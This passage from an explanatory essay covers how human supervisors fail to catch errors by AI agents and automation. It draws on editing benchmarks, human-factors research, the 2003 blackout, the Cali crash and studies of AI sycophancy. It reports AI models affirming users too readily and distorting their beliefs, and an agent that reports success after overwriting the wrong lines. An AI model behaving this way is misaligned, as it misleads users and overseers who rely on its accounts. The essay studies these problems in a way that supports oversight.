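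A second AI model is not a reliable check on such alterations. Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to judge how closely pairs of documents matched in meaning. On the harder cases, where the two documents were similar in length, its ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the field-specific scores. AI judges tended to overrate damaged documents because these still looked much like the originals.

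### Do the errors compound?

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as "compounding over long interaction". Their results support the claim that damage accumulates, but the averages don't support the stronger claims that it grows faster and faster or that each round trip destroys the same fraction of the remaining content. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% of the content on the first round trip. At that rate, it would have kept 0.968^10, or 72%, after ten, but it kept 80.9%.

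| Model | Score after one round trip | Score after ten at the same rate of loss | Actual score after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

All 19 models finished with higher scores than their first round trip would predict. Gemini lost 13.4 points in the first five round trips and 5.7 in the last five. Losses also slowed in longer tests of 100 edits but did not stop, and GPT 5.4 ended below 60%.

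Part of the slowdown may come from averaging. If half of the documents are easy and lose nothing, while the other half lose 6.4% on each round trip, the average score after one round trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten, it is 76% instead of 72%, even though neither group's rate of loss has changed. The researchers also reused five to ten edits for each document, so later rounds often repeated an edit that had already caused its errors.

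The averages also make the decline look smoother than it was. Most of the loss came from occasional round trips that each lost at least 10 points. These accounted for about 80% or more of the loss, depending on the model, and 62% of Gemini's runs had none. This is closer to the p^t pattern, in which a run stays intact until something breaks, than to the steady drift of the Royal Majesty. Checking a random edit will therefore usually find nothing wrong, whereas comparing the document before and after every edit has a good chance of exposing a large loss.

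Some of the evidence for compounding is weaker than it looks. Each additional 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in a document lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. Laban and colleagues say that length and the number of edits "compound multiplicatively", but a loss that grew by 0.7 points each round trip would have reached 7 points after ten. There is better evidence from irrelevant files. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and 6.3 after ten, more than ten times as much. For GPT 5.1, though, the benefit only doubled.

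Earlier errors sometimes made later work impossible. In about 8% of the edits from the lowest-scoring round trips, the model could no longer carry out the instructions because previous edits had removed or damaged what the instructions referred to. These runs fit Ross and Bagnell's pattern but seem to be a small part of the total.

### What the scores mean for real work

In Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Laban and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. Few people would split and merge the same accounts ten times without looking at them. The researchers say commercial systems can reduce the losses with verification loops and specialised tools, but they don't say by how much. When they gave four models simple tools to run code and edit files directly, final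 scores were an average of 6 points lower than without the tools. They warn that this basic setup does not represent systems that companies have optimised for particular jobs.

The scores also cover only models available in early 2026, and newer agents may do considerably better. Within OpenAI's GPT family, the final score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between models released 16 months apart. But *DocOps*, a benchmark published in July 2026, found that agents still often made edits that looked right locally while losing track of the document as a whole. The most common problem was accepting a plausible-looking result without checking that it worked as intended.

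Newer tools try to catch errors during editing. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the example of an agent that replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file after the text has moved down by one line. The agent overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. If the tool first checks that the intended text is still there, the edit fails visibly instead, and the agent or its user can fix the problem.

*RevGuard* (2026) attaches a contract to each edit specifying the document version, which files the agent may change and by how much, and which passages it must keep. One language model drafts the contract and another reviews it, but ordinary software with fixed rules produces the final version. This software is less likely to make the same mistakes as a language model, but it can protect only what the contract covers. It may also block a harmful change without producing the edit the user wanted, so *RevGuard*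 reports safety and usefulness separately.

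## Why supervisors stop finding errors

Errors that an edit contract does not cover get through unless the person supervising the agent finds them. That person has usually seen the agent do well many times. Psychologists studied people in this position decades before AI agents existed, mostly in control rooms and cockpits. Their work suggests that even capable, motivated supervisors miss errors, often because of how the job is set up.

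### Bainbridge's ironies

Companies often automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can make those operators more important while making them worse at the job.

Her argument starts with the tasks left to the operator. Designers automate whatever they can, so the operator tends to get the hard cases, such as starting up a plant or dealing with a fault nobody foresaw. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and designers may give little thought to helping anyone do them.

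The operator then loses the skill that the leftover tasks require. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make the output swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so someone who has watched an automatic controller for years may perform like a beginner when taking over from it. The process may start to swing, and the operator can't easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing it. People usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

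Knowledge also fades. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since. Operators need time, too, to learn what the process is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a machine in an emergency doesn't get this preparation.

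Between emergencies, the operator has to watch. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Plants therefore rely on automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm system fails. Making operators log the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

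The last irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, and then asks a person to check its decisions. If the computer considers more factors and works faster, the person cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this kind of checking "an impossible task", which is too strong as a general rule, because an answer can be much easier to check than to find. For example, people can check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved. Her point applies best where checking means doing the work again, as with a reorganised ledger of several hundred entries.

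Automation can still help operators. Bainbridge cites research in which people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In emergencies involving the aircraft itself, pilots reported planning more with the autopilot on, perhaps because it freed them to think. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise practise by switching the process to manual.

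### Three conditions for surprise

Bainbridge's operators at least know roughly what their machine is supposed to be doing. The airline pilots in Woods and Sarter's research often did not, and asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Woods and Sarter found that automation is most likely to surprise people when three conditions coincide:

1. It acts without an instruction immediately beforehand.
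2. Its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works in different situations.
3. It gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

A thermostat might switch to an energy-saving mode after four hours without movement in the hall. If its owner is reading upstairs and doesn't know about this feature, she finds out when she gets cold, because the only sign of the change is a small green leaf on the screen. She would not have been surprised if she had selected the mode herself, known the rule or heard a beep.

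She learned of the change from its effects, like the crews who noticed a misunderstanding only when the aircraft did something odd. This hardly matters in a house. In aviation, Woods and Sarter saw many such breakdowns in simulators and found that they also happened occasionally on real flights. Most of those had no significant consequences, but some contributed significantly to a small number of near misses and accidents.

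Woods and Sarter describe an escalation principle, in which a situation demands more of people's attention and communication as it becomes more unusual or critical. Surprises tend to come at such times, so an operator who is out of practice has to work out what the machine is doing while handling many other tasks.

AI agents meet the first condition by design, so whether an agent's supervisor is surprised will depend mainly on the other two.

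### Experiments on complacency

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch.

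For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those with changing reliability.

The usual explanation is that people stop checking a machine that works well. Consistency may also matter, because the constant-reliability condition included a routine that was steadily poor. Perhaps people remember to check a machine when its performance keeps changing.

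When participants had nothing to do except monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. This qualifies Bainbridge's claim about vigilance. Participants were able to watch for failures, but they gave less attention to the automated task when they also had two others to do. The sessions lasted only half an hour, so they provide little evidence about monitoring late in a night shift.

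In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found a related problem, automation bias, in which people using imperfect decision aids overlook problems the aid does not point out or follow its advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

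### Complacency or good sense?

A supervisor who misses an error has not necessarily been complacent. Attention spent on one task is not available for another, and it makes sense to spend less of it on a machine that rarely fails. If p is the chance of an error, d the share of errors that a check would catch, L the cost of an error that gets through and c the cost of checking, then a check is worthwhile when

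p × d × L > c

Suppose that checking an invoice takes a bookkeeper five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that each missed error takes four hours to fix later. Checking saves time only if more than about 2.6% of invoices contain an error. If an AI agent makes an error in 1% of invoices, the bookkeeper should check none, even though every error will get through. A researcher who counted only missed errors would call this complacency. If each missed error took forty hours to fix, the threshold would fall to about 0.26%, and she should check every invoice.

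To distinguish complacency from a sensible use of attention, researchers need to compare people's monitoring with the best they could have done. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes this comparison for a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on the automation's reliability. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than they could have, so they were not simply using their attention sensibly. But they became more efficient over time, which does not fit complacency either, since complacency should grow as good results accumulate.

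One possible explanation is that the participants were still learning to handle the tasks together. Another is that their priorities differed from the researchers', because the best strategy depends on how one weighs the drawbacks of looking at a display against those of missing a fault.

A supervisor needs to know the error rate to decide how much to check, but the less she checks, the harder the rate is to estimate. Suppose an agent produces 100 invoices a week and two of them contain errors. A bookkeeper checks 20 at random each week and catches half of the errors in them. On average, she will find one error every five weeks, or one for every 500 invoices the agent produces. If she takes this as the error rate, her estimate will be ten times too low.

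She may then decide that she can safely check only ten invoices a week. If the agent's error rate stays the same, she will now find an error every ten weeks, and the agent will seem twice as reliable. If its error rate doubles, she will still find one every five weeks and won't notice the change. She can avoid most of this problem by dividing the number of errors she finds by the number of invoices she checks. At the original error rate, this gives one in 100, which is half the true rate because she misses half of the errors in the invoices she checks.

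### The lumberjack effect

The harm from missed errors also depends on how much of the work the machine does, which researchers call the degree of automation. A machine might only collect information, or it might also interpret it, recommend an action or carry the action out. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that a higher degree of automation improves results and reduces workload while the automation works, but leads to worse results when it fails.

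*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a meta-analysis of 18 studies. People with more automation did better in routine work and had a lighter workload, but they knew less about the state of the system and coped less well when the automation failed. The trade-off was steepest in the step from automation that only interprets a situation to automation that also selects the action.

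A higher degree of automation can still be the better choice despite the lumberjack effect. Suppose two versions of a tool each fail in 5 of every 1,000 jobs. With the simpler version, people catch and correct four of the five failures but make ten mistakes of their own in the other jobs, so 11 jobs go wrong. With the more automated version, they correct only one failure but make just two mistakes of their own, so six jobs go wrong. The second version is better, but uncaught tool failures cause two-thirds of its bad results, compared with one in 11 for the first.

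Few of the 18 studies involved professionals doing realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that experiments can predict performance in complex systems, looked for the effect among trained operators in a simulated nuclear power plant. The operators followed procedures with varying degrees of computer help. More automation did not make them worse at handling a failure, and by one measure they were more aware of the plant's state. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

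Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed while the computer kept working, so the experiment did not test what happens when the automation itself fails. A computer that helps people deal with faults could easily improve their response to a fault elsewhere. The awareness measure also covered which readings mattered, not their current values, and the operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. These are good reasons not to treat the study as a refutation, but they are not evidence that the effect exists in real control rooms, which Wickens and colleagues accept is an open question.

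### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working. The operators received no new alarms after 14:14. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the organisation that oversees the reliability of North America's power grid, they did not begin to suspect a problem with the software for more than 90 minutes.

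By then they had little time left. The blackout began a few minutes after 16:00 and affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the official investigation's *Interim Report* (2003). Parts of the United States had no power for two days.

The blackout began with ordinary faults. EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* describes how one of FirstEnergy's power plants shut down unexpectedly and three of the company's high-capacity lines short-circuited on trees it had failed to trim. The loss of another line, Sammis-Star, then cut a main route for power into northern Ohio and overloaded neighbouring lines, and the failure spread. According to Shepard's *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout* (2003), FirstEnergy said afterwards that it had not noticed the line failures because the alarm system was not working.

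An operator who hears no alarms will naturally assume that nothing is wrong, and is usually right. But a long silence can also be a sign of a broken alarm, much like the unchanging 12.7 knots in the Royal Majesty's log. If a working system produces r alarms an hour on average, and they arrive independently of one another, the chance of hearing none for t hours is

P(silence) = e^(−rt)

In a control room that normally receives four alarms an hour, 90 minutes of silence would happen by chance only about once in 400 such periods, so it is a useful warning that the alarm has failed. In a room that receives one alarm every two hours, the same silence would happen almost half the time, so it gives supervisors little reason to suspect a fault. A failed alarm therefore becomes harder to notice as the system runs better.

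NERC held the operators partly responsible for not recognising that the alarm system had failed. Had they known, they could have warned neighbouring companies and the regional grid coordinator to watch FirstEnergy's network more closely, although no specific procedure required this. The criticism seems fair in that the operators could have asked why they had received no alarms for so long. But Bainbridge had asked twenty years earlier who would notice when an alarm system stopped working, and relying on the operators was a poor answer.

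The operators had some access to other information. Shepard reports that the regional coordinator's staff spoke to FirstEnergy at least three times while the problems in Ohio were growing. A phone call from someone with different instruments can provide an independent check, but only if the caller has good information and the listener is willing to doubt their own screens.

One piece of software does not explain the whole blackout, as BTW Media points out. The official *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, identified four groups of causes: FirstEnergy did not understand its own system well enough, did not know what state it was in and did not trim its trees, and the regional coordinators gave too little support. The alarm failure did not bring down any lines, but it left the operators less time to respond. According to the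 Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, a step no operator would deliberately take without knowing how bad conditions had become.

### Supervising a coding agent

FirstEnergy's operators were missing information. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied people who had everything they needed to find an error. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment describing the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the check. The researchers had told participants that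 the check covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high after a miss as after a fix, so a manager could not have used it to decide whose work to check again.

Most of those who missed a defect had not simply accepted the code. The table shows how far they got.

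| What the participant did | Silent defects not fixed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

One task was to calculate what each member of a gym-like business owed. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To try that test, participants first had to think that refunds might be handled wrongly. Nine of the 12 people whose code had this defect fixed it. In another task, the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in the same room, and only one person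 in 12 fixed that. Because results differed so much between tasks, the overall rate of 39% depends as much on the six defects as on the participants.

Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom used them. These results fit Bainbridge's argument that checking a machine's work requires much of the skill needed to do it, and that watching a machine is a poor way to learn that skill.

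Successful participants also spent longer on the task, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for the rest. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defects they found, so the difference does not prove that slower checking is better.

### Does a visible failure wake people up?

In interviews before the main study, one AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that finding a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it". The main study provides weak evidence that this effect is real but brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

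The second figure comes from only six people, and the two groups had partly different tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive, not conclusive. The numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The paper gives a 40% success rate for all silent defects that followed a visible failure in the same round, which would be 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to 13 successes. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 2 of 11.

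Participants did about as well on silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%) as on those that came before one (39%). This comparison is limited because everyone did three tasks, saw their results, and then did three more with the types of defect in the same order. By the second round, all participants had already seen a visible failure, including those whose silent defects were counted as coming before one.

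The results shown between the rounds may have helped more. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They made extra checks about 91% of the time in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases in the second round, up from 31% in the first. One participant, who had felt sure of all three solutions and then learned that one had failed, reported checking more thoroughly afterwards. Practice could also explain some of the improvement.

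The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so the study did not test complacency after a long run of success. If people missed most silent defects even when the agent failed this often, not knowing what to check must be a large part of the problem. People may check more carefully at work than in a laboratory, where one participant said the tasks felt "low stakes", but they may also check less after months of good results.

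### When a person is a poor safeguard

Some human-factors researchers conclude from findings like these that, in high-stakes work, nobody should rely on a person to monitor a machine that is good enough to trust but not good enough to leave alone. They argue that the machine should either be much better than a human expert or do only part of the job, leaving the person with real decisions to make. In their view, a fairly reliable machine is more dangerous than an obviously unreliable one, because people keep checking the unreliable one.

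An invented example shows how a better machine could produce worse results. Each row covers 10,000 jobs.

| Machine's errors | Share the supervisor catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 200 | 30% | 140 |
| 10 | 0% | 10 |

The second machine makes a fifth as many errors as the first, but its supervisor misses 70% of them instead of 10%, so more errors go unnoticed in total. Reducing a machine's errors has this effect only when the share missed grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks.

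This condition limits the argument, because the most supervisors can do is miss every error. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed to fix 61% of silent defects. If an agent made 40% fewer of these defects, fewer would get through even if its supervisors stopped checking altogether. The danger is greatest where supervisors catch nearly everything, as a good airline crew might, and a slightly better machine leads them to relax.

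The claim about unreliable machines is also doubtful. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures poorly when the automation's reliability was constant, including when it was steadily low, and the coding agent's frequent failures did not make its supervisors good at finding silent defects. But people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, so human monitors may still do well in short shifts with no competing work, if they can recognise an error when they see one.

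Being better than a person on average doesn't make a machine safe to leave unsupervised. FirstEnergy's alarm software could presumably monitor the network better than any operator, and replacing it with a person would have made no sense. But when the software failed, alarms stopped for every line at once, and nothing in the control room made the failure obvious.

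## Instructions that nobody questions

A supervisor can catch every error in a machine's work and still get a bad result if the instruction was wrong. Unchallenged intent is a goal or instruction that is carried out without anyone or anything testing whether it is right. Capable machines that follow instructions make it more common. Someone who needs three colleagues to help with a plan will probably hear objections, and someone who does the work by hand may notice a problem along the way. Someone who types one sentence to an AI agent may get neither warning.

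Suppose a charity's director asks an agent to email donors. She might have the wrong goal, such as asking everyone for money every week, which will drive many of them away. She might have a good goal but state it wrongly, for example by attaching last year's list when she wants to thank this year's donors. Or her goal might become outdated, as when she schedules an appeal for a new roof and an insurer agrees to pay for it before the emails go out.

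Each of these errors needs a different check. If the agent shows the director the list before sending anything, she may notice that it is the wrong one. That would not stop the weekly appeals, because she wants them. Somebody would have to ask what she expects them to achieve. The roof appeal was right when she approved it, so only a check shortly before sending would help.

### Why progress looks like approval

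Once the work starts, each completed step can make the goal look better founded. The agent finds the addresses, drafts the text and fixes a broken link, and the project seems to be going well. But the agent would do all this equally well for a bad appeal. If it completes 99% of steps whether the goal is right or wrong, twenty completed steps multiply the odds that the goal is right by

(0.99 / 0.99)^20 = 1

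They are no evidence at all. Meanwhile there is less and less left to do, so stopping seems more and more wasteful.

A lack of objections can be evidence that an instruction is good, but only if somebody would have objected to a bad one. Suppose a colleague questions 60% of bad instructions and 5% of good ones. She stays silent on 40% of the bad ones and 95% of the good ones, so her silence is about 2.4 times as likely if the instruction is good. If an assistant who never questions anything takes over from her, silence is no longer evidence, but a director who is used to the colleague may still treat it as approval.

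### American Airlines Flight 965

On the night of 20 December 1995, a Boeing 757 from Miami was descending towards Cali, Colombia, through a long valley between mountains of up to 14,000 feet. The aircraft had no faults, and visibility was more than 10 kilometres. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's civil aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, describes how the crew flew into a mountain within five minutes of a change of plan.

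The pilots had prepared to land on runway 01. At 21:36:31 the controller offered them runway 19, which they could approach straight from the north. The flight had left almost two hours late, and the captain wanted to make up time, apparently because of the cabin crew's rest requirements. The pilots agreed to the change in four seconds. The first officer said they would "have to scramble to get down". They had to find and study a new chart, enter and check a new approach in the flight computer, and descend faster than planned.

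The new approach led to Rozo, a radio beacon near the runway, marked R on the chart. One of the pilots entered R in the flight computer, which listed 12 beacons with that letter, nearest first. Rozo was not among them because the database stored it only under its full name. The pilot selected the first one, Romeo, near Bogotá, 132 miles to the east-northeast. The autopilot turned the aircraft left towards Romeo, and the aircraft flew east for about a minute, still descending.

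American Airlines required pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before changing course through the computer, but this crew did neither. In later simulations at Boeing, entering R produced a dashed line on the map that ran off the display to the east-northeast, and the aircraft turned only when somebody confirmed the entry. A second pilot who looked at the map could therefore have caught the mistake before the aircraft turned.

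An earlier instruction made the confusion worse. The controller had asked the crew to report passing Tulua, a beacon north of the airport. The captain had set a course direct to Cali, and the computer then deleted every point in between, including Tulua. The crew kept looking for Tulua after they had passed it. At 21:38:49 the first officer asked where they were, and the captain soon admitted that he didn't know. They eventually turned right, back towards the runway, but a mountain was now in the way. The ground warning sounded at 21:41:15, and the cockpit recording ended 13 seconds later. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

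All three kinds of error appear in this flight. The pilots accepted a runway they had too little time to prepare for. They stated one instruction wrongly, entering R when they meant Rozo. Once neither knew where the aircraft was, the plan to land no longer fit the circumstances, but Aeronautica Civil found no evidence that either pilot reconsidered it. Its list of probable causes includes the crew's failure to break off the approach "despite numerous cues". The contributing factors, as Aviation Safety Network records them, include the deletion of the intermediate points and the mismatch between the names in the computer and on the charts.

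The controller also had some evidence of trouble. The captain asked to fly direct to Rozo and then follow the Rozo arrival, which made little sense because Rozo was at the far end of that route. But the controller had no radar and knew only enough English for routine messages. Aeronautica Civil thought he would have found it very difficult to question an airline captain, and concluded that he had not contributed to the accident, though it was judging him partly by its own rules. He may have done everything those rules required, but the crew had wrongly assumed that he could keep them clear of the mountains.

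### When the captain doesn't answer

Before the 1979 crash on Cape Cod, the captain failed to answer his first officer, but he seldom answered even when he was well, so his silence was hard to interpret. An incapacitated captain is only 1.1 times as likely to be silent as a healthy one who leaves 90% of calls unanswered, but 100 times as likely as a healthy one who leaves 1% unanswered.

The aircraft was an Air New England Twin Otter with ten people on board, according to Aviation Safety Network. Norman adds that the captain had recently hired the first officer and often flew low, so even the low approach may not have seemed unusual. The first officer testified that he had made all the required calls except one. The NTSB accepted that the captain's silence would probably not have alerted him, but thought the steep path, rapid descent and high speed should have.

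First officers were also slow to act in a United Airlines simulator study in which captains feigned incapacity. The NTSB, whose report Norman quotes, said the study showed "a significant reluctance of the first officer to take control". Crews took between 30 seconds and four minutes to correct the problem, and 25% of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. An airliner on a normal approach descends at roughly 700 feet a minute, so it would lose between 350 and 2,800 feet in that time.

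Some first officers had little reason to think their job included challenging the captain. Less than three weeks before the Cape Cod crash, an aircraft of another small airline, Downeast, crashed at Rockland, Maine. NTSB investigators found that Downeast's flight manual gave copilots only three duties: keeping the aircraft clean, keeping the passengers comfortable and doing whatever else the captain commanded. Flight Safety Foundation (1990) repeats a cockpit joke that the hardest adjustment for a new captain is getting used to being right all the time. It considers subtle incapacitation more dangerous in a captain than in other crew members, because most captains constantly check their subordinates.

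### Errors that went unchallenged

NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) summarises a 1994 NTSB study of 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 that involved crew errors. Investigators identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge somebody else's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 17 accidents, the captain made a poor tactical decision and the first officer did not challenge it. More than half of these decisions were failures to do something the situation required.

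In 26 cases, captains who were flying the aircraft failed to change course or plan when they needed to, and in 16 of these they should have abandoned a landing. An omission is probably harder to challenge than an action. A first officer who sees the captain reach for the wrong lever knows when to speak, but there may be no obvious moment to say that the captain should already have abandoned the landing.

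These figures do not show that first officers usually keep quiet. If they challenged 95 of every 100 dangerous decisions, every challenge prevented an accident, and the other five flights crashed, investigators would still find an unchallenged error in every crash.

The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers each flew about half of all flights. Accidents were therefore at least about four times as common with the captain at the controls. One explanation is that captains correct first officers more readily than first officers correct captains. But captains may also take over the more difficult landings, which would raise their share of accidents even if both pilots spoke up equally.

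People may also hesitate when they don't know each other well. The captain and first officer were on their first day of duty together in 11 of the 15 accidents for which the NTSB had this information, a much higher share than it would have expected among crews in general.

### Pressing on with the plan

Plan continuation means sticking with a plan after conditions have changed enough to call for a different one. According to the NTSB, NASA researchers re-examined the same 37 accidents and found that this was the most common type of decision error. They noted that continuing takes less mental effort than working out a new plan, and that the signs of trouble are often ambiguous or appear gradually. Pressure to arrive on time, save fuel and avoid inconveniencing passengers also encourages crews to continue.

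People can also miss a problem by judging each sign separately. Suppose a pilot initially estimates a 2% chance that the approach will go badly wrong, then notices four independent signs, each twice as likely to appear on an approach that goes badly wrong as on one that doesn't. Together, the signs multiply the odds by 16 and raise the chance to about 25%, which is enough to make a pilot with a 20% threshold turn back. But if the pilot explains each sign away before considering the next, the pilot's estimate never exceeds 4%, and the pilot continues.

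Aeronautica Civil lists four signs that the Cali crew should have abandoned the approach. They had not reviewed it properly or got each other's approval for course changes, they could not find the beacons they needed, and they flew for over a minute roughly at right angles to the correct course. The signs were not independent, since all of them came partly from hurrying, but together they were strong evidence. The captain probably blamed the missing beacon on ordinary confusion with the flight computer, which pilots often experienced and which usually cleared up if they kept working with it.

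### Training people to speak up

Airlines had tried to address these problems with crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate, share work and make decisions together. After its 1994 study, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require airlines to train crews in challenging errors, including simulator sessions and practice for captains in being challenged. The FAA put most of this into its guidance to airlines instead of requiring it, and the NTSB accepted the alternative.

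The Cali crew had received good training of this kind. More than 95% of American Airlines pilots, probably including these two, had taken a course that used the report on a 1992 crash near Kathmandu. In that crash, too, the pilots lost track of beacons behind them and kept consulting the flight computer while flying towards a mountain. Aeronautica Civil concluded that even excellent training could not ensure that crews would apply it under stress, because people who have lost track of their situation may not realise it.

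The NTSB blamed the 1997 crash of Korean Air Flight 801 on Guam, which killed 228 people, on the captain's poorly briefed and executed approach and the first officer's and flight engineer's failure to monitor and cross-check it effectively. It named inadequate training as a contributing factor. Two crashes, one after good training and one after poor training, can't show how often training helps. A fairer test would give trained and untrained crews the same planted error in a simulator and count how many challenge it, much as United tested reactions to an incapacitated captain.

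### AI systems that agree too readily

A first officer may keep quiet out of fear or respect. An AI system may do so because its training has made it sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

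In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues counted how often a reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done, leaving out replies that took no side. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed 39% of the actions, and the models' rate was 47% higher. That gap is probably in percentage points, because the human rate on another set of questions was zero, and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. That set consisted of 2,000 posts in which people asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong and voters decided that they were. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

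The Decoder describes a case in which somebody hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Voters blamed every writer in the Reddit sample, so the test can show that a model is too lenient but not that it is too harsh. Popular votes are also an imperfect standard, and the researchers note that the votes probably reflect American norms. Still, siding with half of these writers is a poor result for anyone who wants an outside opinion.

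Cheng and colleagues also tested in experiments how such replies affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either an agreeable AI reply or one that reflected the human consensus that they were wrong. In another, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable or a less agreeable model. The table shows the estimated effect of the agreeable version on scales from 1 to 7.

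| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the agreeable model more and were more willing to use it again. One possible reason for the effect is that agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

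Neither experiment included a group that received no AI reply, so the difference could come partly from critical replies making people doubt themselves, not only from agreeable ones making them more confident. In the second experiment, the researchers could not know who had been right. Participants reported what they were willing to do, which may differ from what they did. The evidence that people prefer agreeable replies, and that these replies affect how they see a dispute, is stronger than the evidence that the replies damage their relationships.

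### Ratings of real conversations

Real conversations give a better idea of how common serious cases are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values.

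About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted false beliefs in about one in 2,100, and that a user had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. Some users, for example, sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, since people don't always return to a chat to report what happened. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

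In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or adopted moral judgements that were not their own.

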